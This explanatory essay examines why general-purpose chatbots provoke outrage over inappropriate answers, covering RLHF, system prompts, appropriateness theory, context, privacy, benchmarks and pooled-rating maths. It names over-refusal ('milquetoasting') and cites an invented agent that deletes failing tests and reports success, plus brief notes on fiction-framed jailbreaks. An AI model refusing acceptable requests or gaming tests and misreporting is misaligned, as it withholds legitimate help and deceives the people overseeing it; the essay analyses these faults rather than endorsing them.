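# Why general-purpose chatbots cause public controversies over inappropriate answers, and whether fitting them to their setting reduces them

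## General-purpose chatbots and what makes an answer inappropriate

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that converses with almost anyone about almost anything. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are the best-known examples. Each company offers its chatbot to adults as different as lawyers, novelists and the recently bereaved, with the same default rules for its behaviour. A purpose-built chatbot serves a single task or audience, such as an airline's customers or a class of ten-year-olds, though it may run on the same model as a general-purpose one.

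Since 2016, when a group of users deliberately got Microsoft's Tay to talk abusively, general-purpose chatbots have repeatedly given answers that caused public outrage and led their makers to apologise, change the product or withdraw it. One explanation is that the design is at fault, because a single chatbot with a single standard cannot suit audiences whose norms differ. On this view, chatbots fitted to particular settings would offend less. To assess this explanation, we need to know how a chatbot's manner of answering is shaped and what people object to when they call an answer inappropriate.

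### How companies set a chatbot's behaviour

How a chatbot speaks depends on several layers, which different people control. The bottom layer is a large language model, a neural network that a company trains to predict the next word in a vast body of text. From this training the model gains knowledge, including much tacit knowledge of how people talk, but it also picks up every register in the text, from legal prose to abuse. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, note that a model at this stage can converse competently and still be rude or toxic.

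The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further to change its behaviour. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Kempt and colleagues describe how Google did this for LaMDA, a 2022 chatbot model. Crowdworkers judged, yes or no, whether an answer made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Other measures covered helpfulness, consistency with an assigned role, and whether outside sources supported the answer. A chatbot could pass all of these while using slurs, because only the "safety" measure dealt with norms. That measure was a list of things to avoid: risks of harm, unjust effects on marginalised groups, harmful misinformation, and "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement". Ruling out such opinions is as much a choice about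 tone as about safety, and Google made it for every user.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people who rate chatbot answers can work more like jurors than voters, applying a company's rubric on its behalf whatever their own taste. A stilted answer may therefore reflect the rubric more than the raters' preferences. But when two answers both count as "safe", the choice between them may depend on the whims of engineers and crowdworkers, as Kempt and colleagues observe. Some companies also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them, a method called constitutional AI.

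The system prompt and guardrails are two more layers on top of the trained model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages. It is cheap to change, whereas fine-tuning is slow and expensive. Leibo and colleagues judge that written instructions work best for broad bans, such as one on obscenity throughout an app, and less well for details that depend on context. Guardrails are separate filters that check messages entering or leaving the model and can block them. An embarrassing answer can therefore come from the training text, the rubric, the system prompt or a filter that failed to catch it, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the answer alone.

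Some companies publish how they want their chatbots to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the hard rules are mostly prohibitions and that a default is the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Under these rules, the chatbot should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but it can mock a user who asks for it, despite the default against abuse. The hard rules are an example of baseline limits, which are meant to hold in every setting. The defaults make up a default standard, the rules a chatbot follows when it has no information about its setting.

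A chatbot does not always follow its company's written guidelines. OpenAI gives four reasons: training lags behind changes to the guidelines, training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, no training covers every situation that arises at scale, and a model can learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The guidelines also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record changes in August of that year to the guidance on conversations with teenagers and on questions that rest on false premises.

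### Appropriateness as a pattern of approval

In everyday speech, an inappropriate remark is one that does not fit the occasion. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, build a more precise definition from simpler parts.

The first part is the convention, a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the telephone with "hello" because others do, and another word would serve as well. The paper makes this exact with a thought experiment about memory. Suppose a person with memories m, on observing o, does a with probability p(a | o, m). Now rewrite the memories, so that wherever the person remembers anyone responding to o with a, they remember a different response a′. Call the rewritten memories m′. In a simplified notation, the person is sensitive to convention if both of these hold:

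p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′)

The old response becomes less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. If all of a person's memories of "hello" became memories of "duck duck duck", they would start greeting people that way.

A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a prison sentence. Let m″ be the original memories m, changed only so that at least one memory of somebody doing a includes another person's disapproval. A person is sensitive to sanctions if p(a | o, m″) < p(a | o, m). The disapproval need not have been directed at that person, since hearing about the episode is enough.

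A norm is a pattern of behaviour supported by conventional sanctioning. In a given context, choosing a over a′ is normative when people customarily approve of a or disapprove of a′, and the custom is widespread enough to apply to strangers. A chatbot's answer is appropriate to the extent that it fits what the people concerned approve of in that setting, so the appropriateness of a sentence always depends on those people and the setting.

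On this account, people who share a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to denounce it are sanctioning, and their audience is mostly one another. Leibo and colleagues describe how sharing an outraged post lets people affirm that they belong to a group with almost no effort, and how recommendation algorithms favour such posts. This can create an illusion of unanimity. An outcry is good evidence that somebody holds a norm the answer broke, but its size is a poor measure of how many people share that norm.

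Norms also differ in whether they have a standard wording. Those that do, such as laws and proverbs, are explicit, and the rest are implicit. With an implicit norm such as conversational distance, people agree on who is standing too close but give different answers when asked for the correct distance. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict, as when a road sign sets a limit of 65 miles per hour but drivers expect one another to do 75. Rubrics and system prompts consist of explicit norms, so a model can learn much of ordinary tact only from examples and ratings.

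### Situation, role and culture

What people approve of depends on three kinds of context, which are the situation, each person's role, and the culture. Talking loudly is fine in a park but rude in a cinema during the film. Someone may make fun of their own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has gone too far. The sentence "men should protect women" sounds chivalrous in some cultures and discriminatory in others. These kinds of context also combine. Even where people would object to that sentence, a writing assistant may reasonably use it as dialogue for a medieval knight.

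*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) also concludes that ideas of appropriate behaviour emerge from cultural, situational and interpersonal context together. It gives the example of chatbots for a workplace, for tutoring and for people in personal difficulty, which each need different manners. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms for dealings between people, such as how to behave in a restaurant, from norms for conversation between a person and an AI system. People may, for instance, expect more deference from an AI system than from another human. A chatbot can therefore go wrong by giving bad advice about other people's customs or by being ill-mannered itself.

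To show that researchers can measure both faults, Cheng and colleagues generated prompts around norms from many countries and had language models judge the replies. Depending on the type of norm and whether the prompt named the country, Gemini 2 Flash broke a norm in 16 to 23 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 11 to 15 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4 to 7 per cent. All three did better on the norms of Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than on those of China or South Korea. The models are now old, and nobody checked the judgements against human experts, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, the rates differed between models tested on the same norms, so some of the error evidently depends on how a company builds its model, and not only on the variety of the world's customs.

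*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as if they decide how to act by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? People usually answer by habit, without deliberation. A chatbot that has only a line of text to go on may misjudge the situation, even if it knows a lot about the customs that apply there.

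### Three ways for an answer to be inappropriate

Kempt, Lavie and Nagel take a philosophical approach and sort the norms of conversation by type. Technical-discursive appropriateness means following the rules that make conversation possible, such as not contradicting oneself and giving reasons when asked. Social appropriateness means following the customs of a culture or group. In Germany, for example, people ask "how are you?" when they want to know, while in much of the United States the question is part of the greeting. Moral appropriateness covers what speakers owe one another in any conversation, including some positive duties. If a user mentions a grandmother's recent death and the chatbot ends the conversation as a precaution, its response is morally inappropriate even though it said nothing harmful.

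Kempt and colleagues criticise developers for treating "safe" as if it meant "acceptable". The easiest way to make a chatbot safer is to have it decline more requests, which the paper calls "milquetoasting", after a timid comic-strip character. In one of its examples, ChatGPT refused to say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have. Over-refusal, which is declining a request that was acceptable in its setting, is therefore also inappropriate, and Leibo and colleagues give it the same weight as saying too much.

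Other complaints about chatbots need keeping apart from this one, because the remedies differ. Some invented cases show how:

- **Inappropriate.** A widow asks a funeral home's chatbot for its opening hours. It gives them correctly and adds a pun about death.
- **False.** A user asks for the capital of Australia and the chatbot courteously replies "Sydney".
- **Dangerous.** A hiker asks for a quicker way down a mountain. The chatbot describes a real path, accurately and politely, that crosses an avalanche slope.
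- **Misaligned.** A programmer tells an AI agent to fix some code until it passes its tests. The agent deletes the tests and reports success in impeccable prose.

"Misaligned" here means that the system pursues something other than what the people in charge of it intended. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would prefer to drop the word for many failures and describe them as behaviour that does not suit its context. That description is better for a remark in bad taste, such as the funeral-home pun, which does not suggest a hidden goal. It fits the deleted tests less well, because although one can call the deletion a breach of professional norms, the programmer's problem is that the agent did not do the job. Real incidents often combine several faults. For example, if a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a living person, people will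 call the answer inappropriate, but it is also false, whatever its tone or audience.

### When the local norm is unjust

A definition that rests on customary approval can count an unfair answer as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Linda Babcock and co-authors, which found that women volunteer more often than men for work that has to be done but earns nobody a promotion. Women are also asked to do it more often, and agree more often. Suppose a firm where women do most of this work fine-tunes an assistant on its office messages. A manager asks who should take the minutes and organise the leaving party, and the assistant proposes Priya. Nobody objects, so the suggestion is appropriate by the definition above, even though it is unfair to Priya.

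The theory identifies norms by the sanctioning that people carry out, so Priya's unvoiced disapproval leaves the norm unchanged, even though she is among the people concerned. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They write that "there is no neat mapping of 'appropriate' to 'morally good'", and give slavery as an example of a social order whose conduct once counted as appropriate. Their concept describes what a community upholds, not whether the community is right, so anyone who wants to fit chatbots to settings needs a second standard for deciding which settings not to fit.

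There are two practical reasons for setting baseline limits that apply in every setting. One is that the people an answer harms may be outside the setting. Leibo and colleagues imagine an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, with its members' approval. They assign fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards to the base provider, the company that makes the model, but admit that there is no single answer to when the provider should stop a customer from adapting it. The other reason is that if fit with the setting were the only test, users could pass it by inventing a setting. Kempt and colleagues observe that almost any statement becomes appropriate inside a suitable piece of fiction, which is why so many tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules begin with a story.

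It is harder to decide where the limits should come from. The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished thick morality, the detailed code of a particular culture with its ideas of honour, piety or good manners, from thin morality, the few abstract principles that might hold everywhere. Kempt and colleagues treat moral norms as binding in every context, so those norms would be a natural source of baseline limits. Leibo and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing in a 2025 essay that supposedly neutral principles bring in the assumptions of whoever wrote them, and that people cannot tell by examining their own convictions which ones other cultures share. But they deny that "anything goes", and cite the wide condemnation of war crimes as a principle that people can defend on practical grounds without calling it timeless.

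A company can adopt baseline limits without settling that dispute, but it needs a short list that it can defend in public to people who disagree about most other things. OpenAI's hard rules, for instance, mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Rules like these might stop the worst uses of a customised chatbot, but they would not help Priya. A longer list would catch more cases like hers, but it would bring back the single standard for everybody that customisation was meant to replace.

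### The argument in five premises

Leibo and colleagues hold that the search for one standard of behaviour tends to produce a "lowest common denominator" model, which tries to please too many audiences and pleases none. They would rather see many chatbots, possibly separate apps on one model, each following the norms of its own users. As an explanation of the public controversies, and as a proposal for reducing them, the case needs five premises:

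1. What is appropriate varies with the setting.
2. A general-purpose chatbot often cannot tell which setting it is in.
3. It therefore follows one default standard, which is wrong for some of its users.
4. These errors cause the public controversies.
5. Fitting chatbots to their settings removes the errors without creating as many new ones.

The first premise is close to true by definition. But if some norms bind in every conversation, as Kempt and colleagues believe, an answer that breaks one of them is wrong everywhere, and knowing the setting would not have helped. OpenAI, which develops such a chatbot, supports the second premise, writing that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". But "often" and "rarely" still allow for a chatbot that infers the setting from the conversation or asks about it, and a chatbot that did so reliably would not need a default.

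The theory leaves a gap between its third premise and its fourth. A cautious default should make a chatbot dull, and dull answers seldom cause public controversy. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single standard will be too strict in some areas and too permissive in others, and either fault could cause an outcry. Whether either did so in the notorious cases is a historical question, and the answer can't be assumed. The trouble with Tay, for example, began with users who were trying to cause it.

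The fifth premise is about the balance of errors, so a few successes would not establish it. A chatbot fitted to the wrong setting, or to the right setting when that setting has an unjust norm, makes mistakes that a bland one would have avoided. Leibo and colleagues also point out that users of some apps may be outraged that apps with other standards exist at all. A joke that suits everyone who opened a comedy app can spread as a screenshot to many people who have never opened the app.

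## What a chatbot can tell about its user and setting

The argument's second premise is that a general-purpose chatbot often cannot tell which setting it is in. Suppose someone types "write something funny about my brother's divorce". They might be preparing a toast for the brother's second wedding, at his request, or they might be a teenager planning to post the joke where the brother's children will see it. A joke that suits the wedding could be cruel in the post, and the chatbot cannot distinguish the two cases from the message alone.

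### What the chatbot has to go on

Leibo and colleagues point out that a user knows who made the chatbot, what it is for and why they opened it, while the chatbot cannot tell who is asking, why, or even whether one person or a crowd will read the answer. They argue that a chatbot in this position can succeed only by using the blandest possible language, which makes it sound like a corporate helpline. They accept this as a reasonable start, since many chatbots do speak for companies, but expect it to work badly as people use chatbots in more areas of life.

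A system that lacks context can also be too harsh. Leibo and colleagues compare chatbots with automated moderation on social media, where filters flag posts in African American English more often than others and rate many posts by drag queens as toxic. In an example they quote, the performer Darienne Lake congratulates someone on appearing on *American Idol* and affectionately calls them a "bitch". A filter would need to account for the speaker and the audience to distinguish this from abuse.

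Their remedy is to put more information into the model's prompt, which requires no retraining. They would begin with information that is public or follows from the product, such as the day's news and weather, holidays, and whether the app is a search engine or a comedy-writing assistant (which a system prompt can state). Their first list also includes the user's region and social role, although somebody has to collect these facts. A second list, which they call sensitive, contains the user's gender, race, other social identities and age (which some companies now estimate from how a person uses the chatbot), as well as the type of place, such as a library or a casino. They advise caution with this second list because a model that uses such information can easily learn to discriminate without anyone intending it, and because the information helps to identify people.

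Leibo and colleagues write that a chatbot has no context at all "beyond what you tell it", but people tell chatbots a great deal, and an hour of conversation can reveal someone's job, rough age and mood. *Discourse over Discourse* (2023) argues that the conversation alone is not enough, because speakers also rely on their physical surroundings and shared background knowledge, and users find it frustrating when a chatbot cannot take these into account. The claim that a chatbot lacks context is therefore strongest for a short opening question and weaker for a long exchange in which the user has explained the problem.

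*Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies already collect past prompts, uploaded files, the time, the user's location and even the device's battery level as stand-ins for the user's situation. The researchers interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI at work, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator, and concluded that the collected contexts tend to get mixed up or go out of date. An accountant with two clients, for example, might get advice for one that reflects the other's affairs. The study is small and concerns usefulness more than offence, but it gives a reason to doubt that collecting more data about users always helps a chatbot understand their present setting better.

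### What it costs to find out

Collecting context also reduces privacy. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that protecting privacy means keeping flows of information within the norms of their context. Two kinds of norm apply. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that norms of appropriateness determine what is appropriate to reveal in a given context. For example, patients tell doctors about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution govern who may pass the information on, and to whom. In later versions of the theory, a flow of information has five elements: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

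On this theory, a chatbot can breach privacy without revealing anything to a stranger. Suppose a user mentions her chemotherapy so that the chatbot will answer her gently. A month later, while colleagues can see her screen, she asks it for help with a budget, and it opens by asking about her treatment. The company already had the information, but the chatbot has used it in a setting where it does not belong. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person study of an AI speech aid, describes the same risk with jokes. A crude remark about how little work researchers do may amuse a friend, but it would be offensive in a meeting with an adviser about research funding. If the system treats all of a person's recorded speech as one conversation, it may repeat the remark to the wrong people, so extra context meant to prevent inappropriate answers can also cause them.

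*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how a chatbot's website can also expose conversations to third-party trackers, companies that follow people across the web. If a tracker receives both the user's email address and the substance of the conversation, it can link the user's name to questions they thought were private.

Asking the user is less intrusive than collecting data in the background. Moss and colleagues report that developers are testing models that ask for missing information, and they favour a more interactive approach over indiscriminate collection. Someone who answers "it's for a wedding toast" has chosen what to reveal and for what purpose, so the flow of information is much easier to defend on Nissenbaum's terms. However, people can lie. Leibo and colleagues expect that jailbreaking, or tricking a model into dropping its rules, would become harder if the model had better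 information about its context. But this can only hold for information the user does not control, which is often the kind that raises the most serious privacy concerns.

### The second audience

Even complete information about the user would not cover everyone who might later read an answer. Social media researchers use the term context collapse for a technology's merging of audiences that people normally keep apart. In a post reproduced on downes.ca, the researcher danah boyd recalls giving talks in 2003 and 2004 about Friendster, an early social network, and about what happened when gay men, technology enthusiasts and devotees of the Burning Man festival realised they were all on the site together.

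Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they imagined as their readers and received 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured friends or fans, some pictured an ideal reader much like themselves, and others said they wrote only for themselves. The real audience could differ from all of these because other users could repost a message to new readers or copy it into an email. Reposted messages were often altered and could lose any reference to the original.

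Usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer at first, and other audiences see it later, when the user shares a screenshot. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, points out that the trouble comes partly from recipients who take a message out of context and share it more widely. A private joke can then pass for a sincere statement. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer may also leave out the request. A novelist might ask for a speech by a bigoted villain and get a good one, but readers who see only the speech may take it for the chatbot's own opinion.

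The user could tell the chatbot about the first audience, but the second does not yet exist when the chatbot answers, so collecting more data cannot identify it. A company could have its chatbot write every answer as if hostile strangers might see it, but that would bring back the helpline manner that Leibo and colleagues complain about. Some controversies could therefore occur even if a chatbot recognised its setting every time.

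Personalisation, in which users adjust a chatbot to their own taste, does not remove the difficulty either. Leibo and colleagues observe that a user could program an assistant to use racist slurs in private, but that the group's norms apply once the assistant deals with other people. *Social Media Clones* (2025) examines AI clones, which act for a person on social media. A clone may imitate how its owner generally behaves and still misjudge a particular exchange. Social networks let people address separate audiences through friends lists and direct messages, but a clone may lack the awareness to use them properly. For this reason, many of the people the clones would represent wanted to supervise them directly.

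### Whether models act on the setting

The missing-context argument assumes that a chatbot would behave well if it had the information. Even with the information, a chatbot can ignore a change of setting that alters the norm, or overreact to one that doesn't, for example by ending a conversation because the user mentions a bereavement.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested for both errors in professional ethics, where the norms are unusually explicit. They used 24 professional codes and similar documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. The requirements differ between professions. For example, a doctor owes patients the truth but may, in rare cases, withhold it when disclosing it would itself cause serious harm, while a lawyer owes honesty first to the court. They turned these rules into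 107 scenarios. In one, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job, and the honest answer is worse than the patient hopes.

Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several older open-weight models, answered each scenario ten times. A panel of three models then judged whether the recommended action matched the profession's rule, giving half marks for hedged answers. The average score was 95.9 per cent, and even the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 90.8 per cent. However, only 46.1 per cent of answers invoked the relevant professional framework as a reason, ranging from 25.6 per cent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the rest appealed to a general principle. A general principle can lead to the right action unless the profession makes an exception to it, so the scenarios with exceptions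 are the harder test, but the models rarely failed those either. In 3.5 per cent of the relevant answers they missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3 per cent they invoked one that did not.

In a second experiment, with 144 scenarios, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied details that should not have affected the answer. The models scored about the same whether the scenario named the profession (89.1 per cent) or left them to infer it (88.1 per cent). Changing how much was at stake made a larger difference. The models averaged 93.7 per cent at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes, even though the researchers kept each pair of scenarios on the same side of any threshold in the professional rules so that the right action stayed the same.

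The average does not show some severe failures. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 per cent when the information had serious consequences for the patient but 8.8 per cent when the consequences were minor, although the doctor's duty of candour was the same. On medical confidentiality, ten of the twelve models did worse when more was at stake, and Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5 per cent at low stakes but 30.0 per cent at high stakes. In both cases the models seem to have disclosed more when the stakes were higher, whether or not the rule called for it.

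The three judges often disagreed about individual answers, and one dramatic result on national security disappeared under one of them. The overall gap between high and low stakes is fairly solid, since it held with each judge alone, at 9.2 to 11.3 points. However, no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios. The scenarios also gave the models much more information than a chatbot often gets. Even those that did not name the profession described the people involved and their relationship. The small effect of naming the profession therefore shows that models can infer a setting from a good description, but they might still fail with a one-line question.

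Naming the country did not reliably help models follow national customs. Cheng and colleagues wrote two versions of each test prompt, one that mentioned the country and one that did not. This table gives the percentage of cases in which each model misled the user about norms for how people should treat one another, followed by the percentage in which the model's own manner towards the user broke a norm.

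| Model | Between people, country unnamed | Between people, country named | Own manner, country unnamed | Own manner, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Naming the country in the prompt clearly improved only Gemini's advice about dealings between people, and Claude did slightly worse. Differences of a point or two may be chance, since each model answered each prompt once. But if the errors had come mainly from not knowing which country was meant, naming it should have removed more of them. The models may not have known the customs, or may have known them and failed to apply them.

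Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, examined knowledge and its application separately. They collected 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, and 975 that they count as universal, such as the ban on torture. A model can err by treating a local norm as universal, which ignores a relevant difference in setting, or by treating a universal norm as local.

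When the researchers asked 21 models to label the norms, no model called more than 7.6 per cent of the local norms universal, but the share of universal norms called local ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 70.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. The pattern reversed when they asked about one country at a time. Some models tied up to 33 per cent of the local norms to a wrong country, while none tied more than 1.8 per cent of the universal norms to any country. Scoring may explain part of this reversal, because neighbouring countries can share a custom and the test accepts only one as its source. Even so, a model's apparent weakness depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

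In the last part of the test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that assigned a norm to the wrong people, and each model had to assess whether they were accurate. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often gave no verdict, the models accepted the mistake or added a new one in 29.0 to 51.2 per cent of cases. They failed on 4.2 to 17.1 per cent of statements claiming that everyone must follow a local custom, but on 47.6 to 86.5 per cent of those presenting a universal norm as the custom of one culture. Success at labelling did not predict success here (the correlation was 0.09). Llama 4 Scout, which had labelled almost every universal norm correctly, failed on 71.3 per cent of the statements that presented such norms as local.

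Liang and colleagues call these failures "harmful", which may be too strong. If a statement merely says that Swedes condemn torture, a model that accepts it has not said that torture is fine elsewhere. The task also asked models to check claims about norms, not to follow the norms in conversation. Still, the gap between labelling and checking suggests that a quiz about customs may be a poor test of a chatbot's tact.

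### Whether a chatbot needs a stake in approval

A rival explanation is that chatbots give inappropriate answers mainly because they have no stake in social norms, rather than because they lack information. Browning and LeCun argue this in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* when Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard chatbots were new. They tried to explain why such systems called a reporter ugly or declared love for strangers. Like Leibo and colleagues, they hold that norms depend on sanctions. People follow norms closely because they feel shame, fear gossip and can lose everything if their reputation suffers. A chatbot has no reputation to defend and gains nothing from approval, so it conforms only loosely, by predicting what people would say. When a user changes the prompt, it may produce a racist tirade, because the training text contains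 plenty of those too.

One of the essay's two claims is that chatbots "don't recognize there are things they shouldn't say". Newer results are strong evidence against this as a claim about what chatbots know. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict people's judgements of 555 cases, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the cases for appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5 did better than 97.8 per cent of participants.

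The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict an average while each person gave their own view. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7, and it rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues found that different models tended to err on the same cases, so switching to another company's model might not help. Despite these errors, the models can estimate well what Americans find inappropriate.

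The other claim is that knowing the norms is not enough without a reason to care about them. In the professional scenarios, models with no reputation to lose usually recommended the right action, which suggests that a stake in approval is unnecessary in ordinary cases. This fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that people mostly behave appropriately out of habit. Browning and LeCun could reply that the models Liang and colleagues tested labelled norms correctly and then let false statements about them pass, as one might expect of a speaker who doesn't care. A simpler explanation is that training has made the models too agreeable. Moss and colleagues note that, because of how companies tune them, chatbots often answer without a good basis, sometimes out of sycophancy.

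Approval does affect a chatbot indirectly, through the people who rate its answers and the company that retrains it after an embarrassment. Browning and LeCun acknowledge this but argue that this method can never keep up, because there are too many ways of saying the wrong thing to predict them all. Their argument is most persuasive for users who set out to break the rules, and none of the tests described here included a user who kept trying to. A persistent pupil might talk a chatbot into a racist tirade even if its instructions said that it was in a school, whereas a teacher who values their job would not give in.

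## One standard for every audience

The argument's third premise is that any single default standard will be wrong for some users. Leibo and colleagues defend it by arguing that two apps may need the same skills but fail in different ways. For instance, swearing is acceptable in a comedy-writing app but not in an app for a kindergarten. A company with one standard for both must either allow swearing, which is too loose for the kindergarten, or ban it, which is too strict for the comedian.

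Chatbots become bland when companies try to please every audience at once. If a company forbids every answer that any audience would object to, each new audience can only shorten the list of permitted answers. If 20 audiences each objected to 10 per cent of possible answers, independently of one another, only about 12 per cent would still be permitted (0.9 to the power of 20). Real objections overlap, so the true share would be higher, but the chatbot would still be limited to the "lowest common denominator", the answers that no audience minds.

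However, a company that gives every audience a veto will never choose a standard that is too loose, while one that follows the majority, for example, might. Whether a default is too strict or too loose therefore depends on how the company chooses it, and one common method is to pool people's ratings.

### How pooled ratings choose an answer

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. The company then gives each answer a score u, choosing the scores that best predict the raters' choices under this formula:

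P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The formula leaves out who the rater was and what they wanted, so the scores have to average over these differences somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that they do so by a well-known voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other answers. (The paper also compares each answer with itself and counts that as half a win, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.)

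When the scores best fit the data, each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. The predicted share rises with the score, so an answer that won more often must have a higher score. Strictly, this result requires unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value.

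Suppose someone writes "my girlfriend just dumped me by text" to a chatbot, which could give a plain and sympathetic answer, make a joke, or refuse to discuss relationships. Sixty per cent of the raters want support and rank the plain answer first, the refusal second and the joke last. The other 40 per cent want comedy and rank the joke first, the plain answer second and the refusal last. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

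| Answer | Against plain | Against joke | Against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Joke | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |

Everyone gets the plain answer, which is a reasonable compromise because it is the first choice of 60 per cent and the second choice of the rest.

If the proportions are reversed, so that 60 per cent of raters want comedy, the plain answer still wins, by 0.7 to 0.6, although most raters prefer the joke. This is because every rater prefers the plain answer to the refusal, while those who want support prefer the refusal to the joke. If the company had not shown raters the refusal, the joke would have won. With all three answers on offer, the joke comes first only when more than two-thirds of raters want comedy, and then those who want support get a joke too. Pooling can thus produce a default that is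 blander than the majority would like or too permissive for a minority.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent who want comedy pretended to prefer a refusal to a plain answer, the joke would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

A more serious weakness is that comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for school pupils applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their ratings train the assistant to mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small annoyance but may keep a poorer pupil from going to college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer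 from comparisons alone. Ignoring intensity does, however, prevent a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained scoring models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, but it was no better than chance at identifying which ordinary answers people found helpful. Pooling produced too loose a standard in this test. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of cases, because harmful answers were often "helpful" too.

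The researchers reduced this figure to 13.4 per cent, with little loss in recognising helpfulness, by estimating a range of scores for each answer and using the bottom of that range. This method finds answers that raters probably disagree about and treats them cautiously, even if nobody recorded who the raters were. But a chatbot that avoids whatever people disagree about will move back towards giving only answers that almost everyone accepts. The dataset is also old, and companies now rely heavily on models that grade answers against a written policy, so a vote among raters explains only part of how a current chatbot behaves.

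### Gains and losses from separating the settings

Suppose the company now gives its chatbot two manners, one for support and one for comedy, and the chatbot guesses which one each user wants. As before, 60 per cent of users want support and 40 per cent want comedy. The chatbot misreads 5 per cent of conversations of each kind. Users then get the plain answer they wanted in 57 per cent of all conversations and the joke they wanted in 38 per cent. In another 2 per cent they get a plain answer when they wanted a joke, and in the remaining 3 per cent they get a joke when they wanted support.

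On one measure this is a great improvement, because 95 per cent of users get their first choice instead of 60 per cent. But under the single standard, nobody who wanted support got a joke. Now users get 38 wanted jokes for every 3 misplaced ones, or about 13 to 1. If a misplaced joke does more than 13 times as much harm as a wanted joke does good, users as a whole were better off with the bland chatbot. Raters' comparisons cannot show whether it does, because they don't record how strong each preference is.

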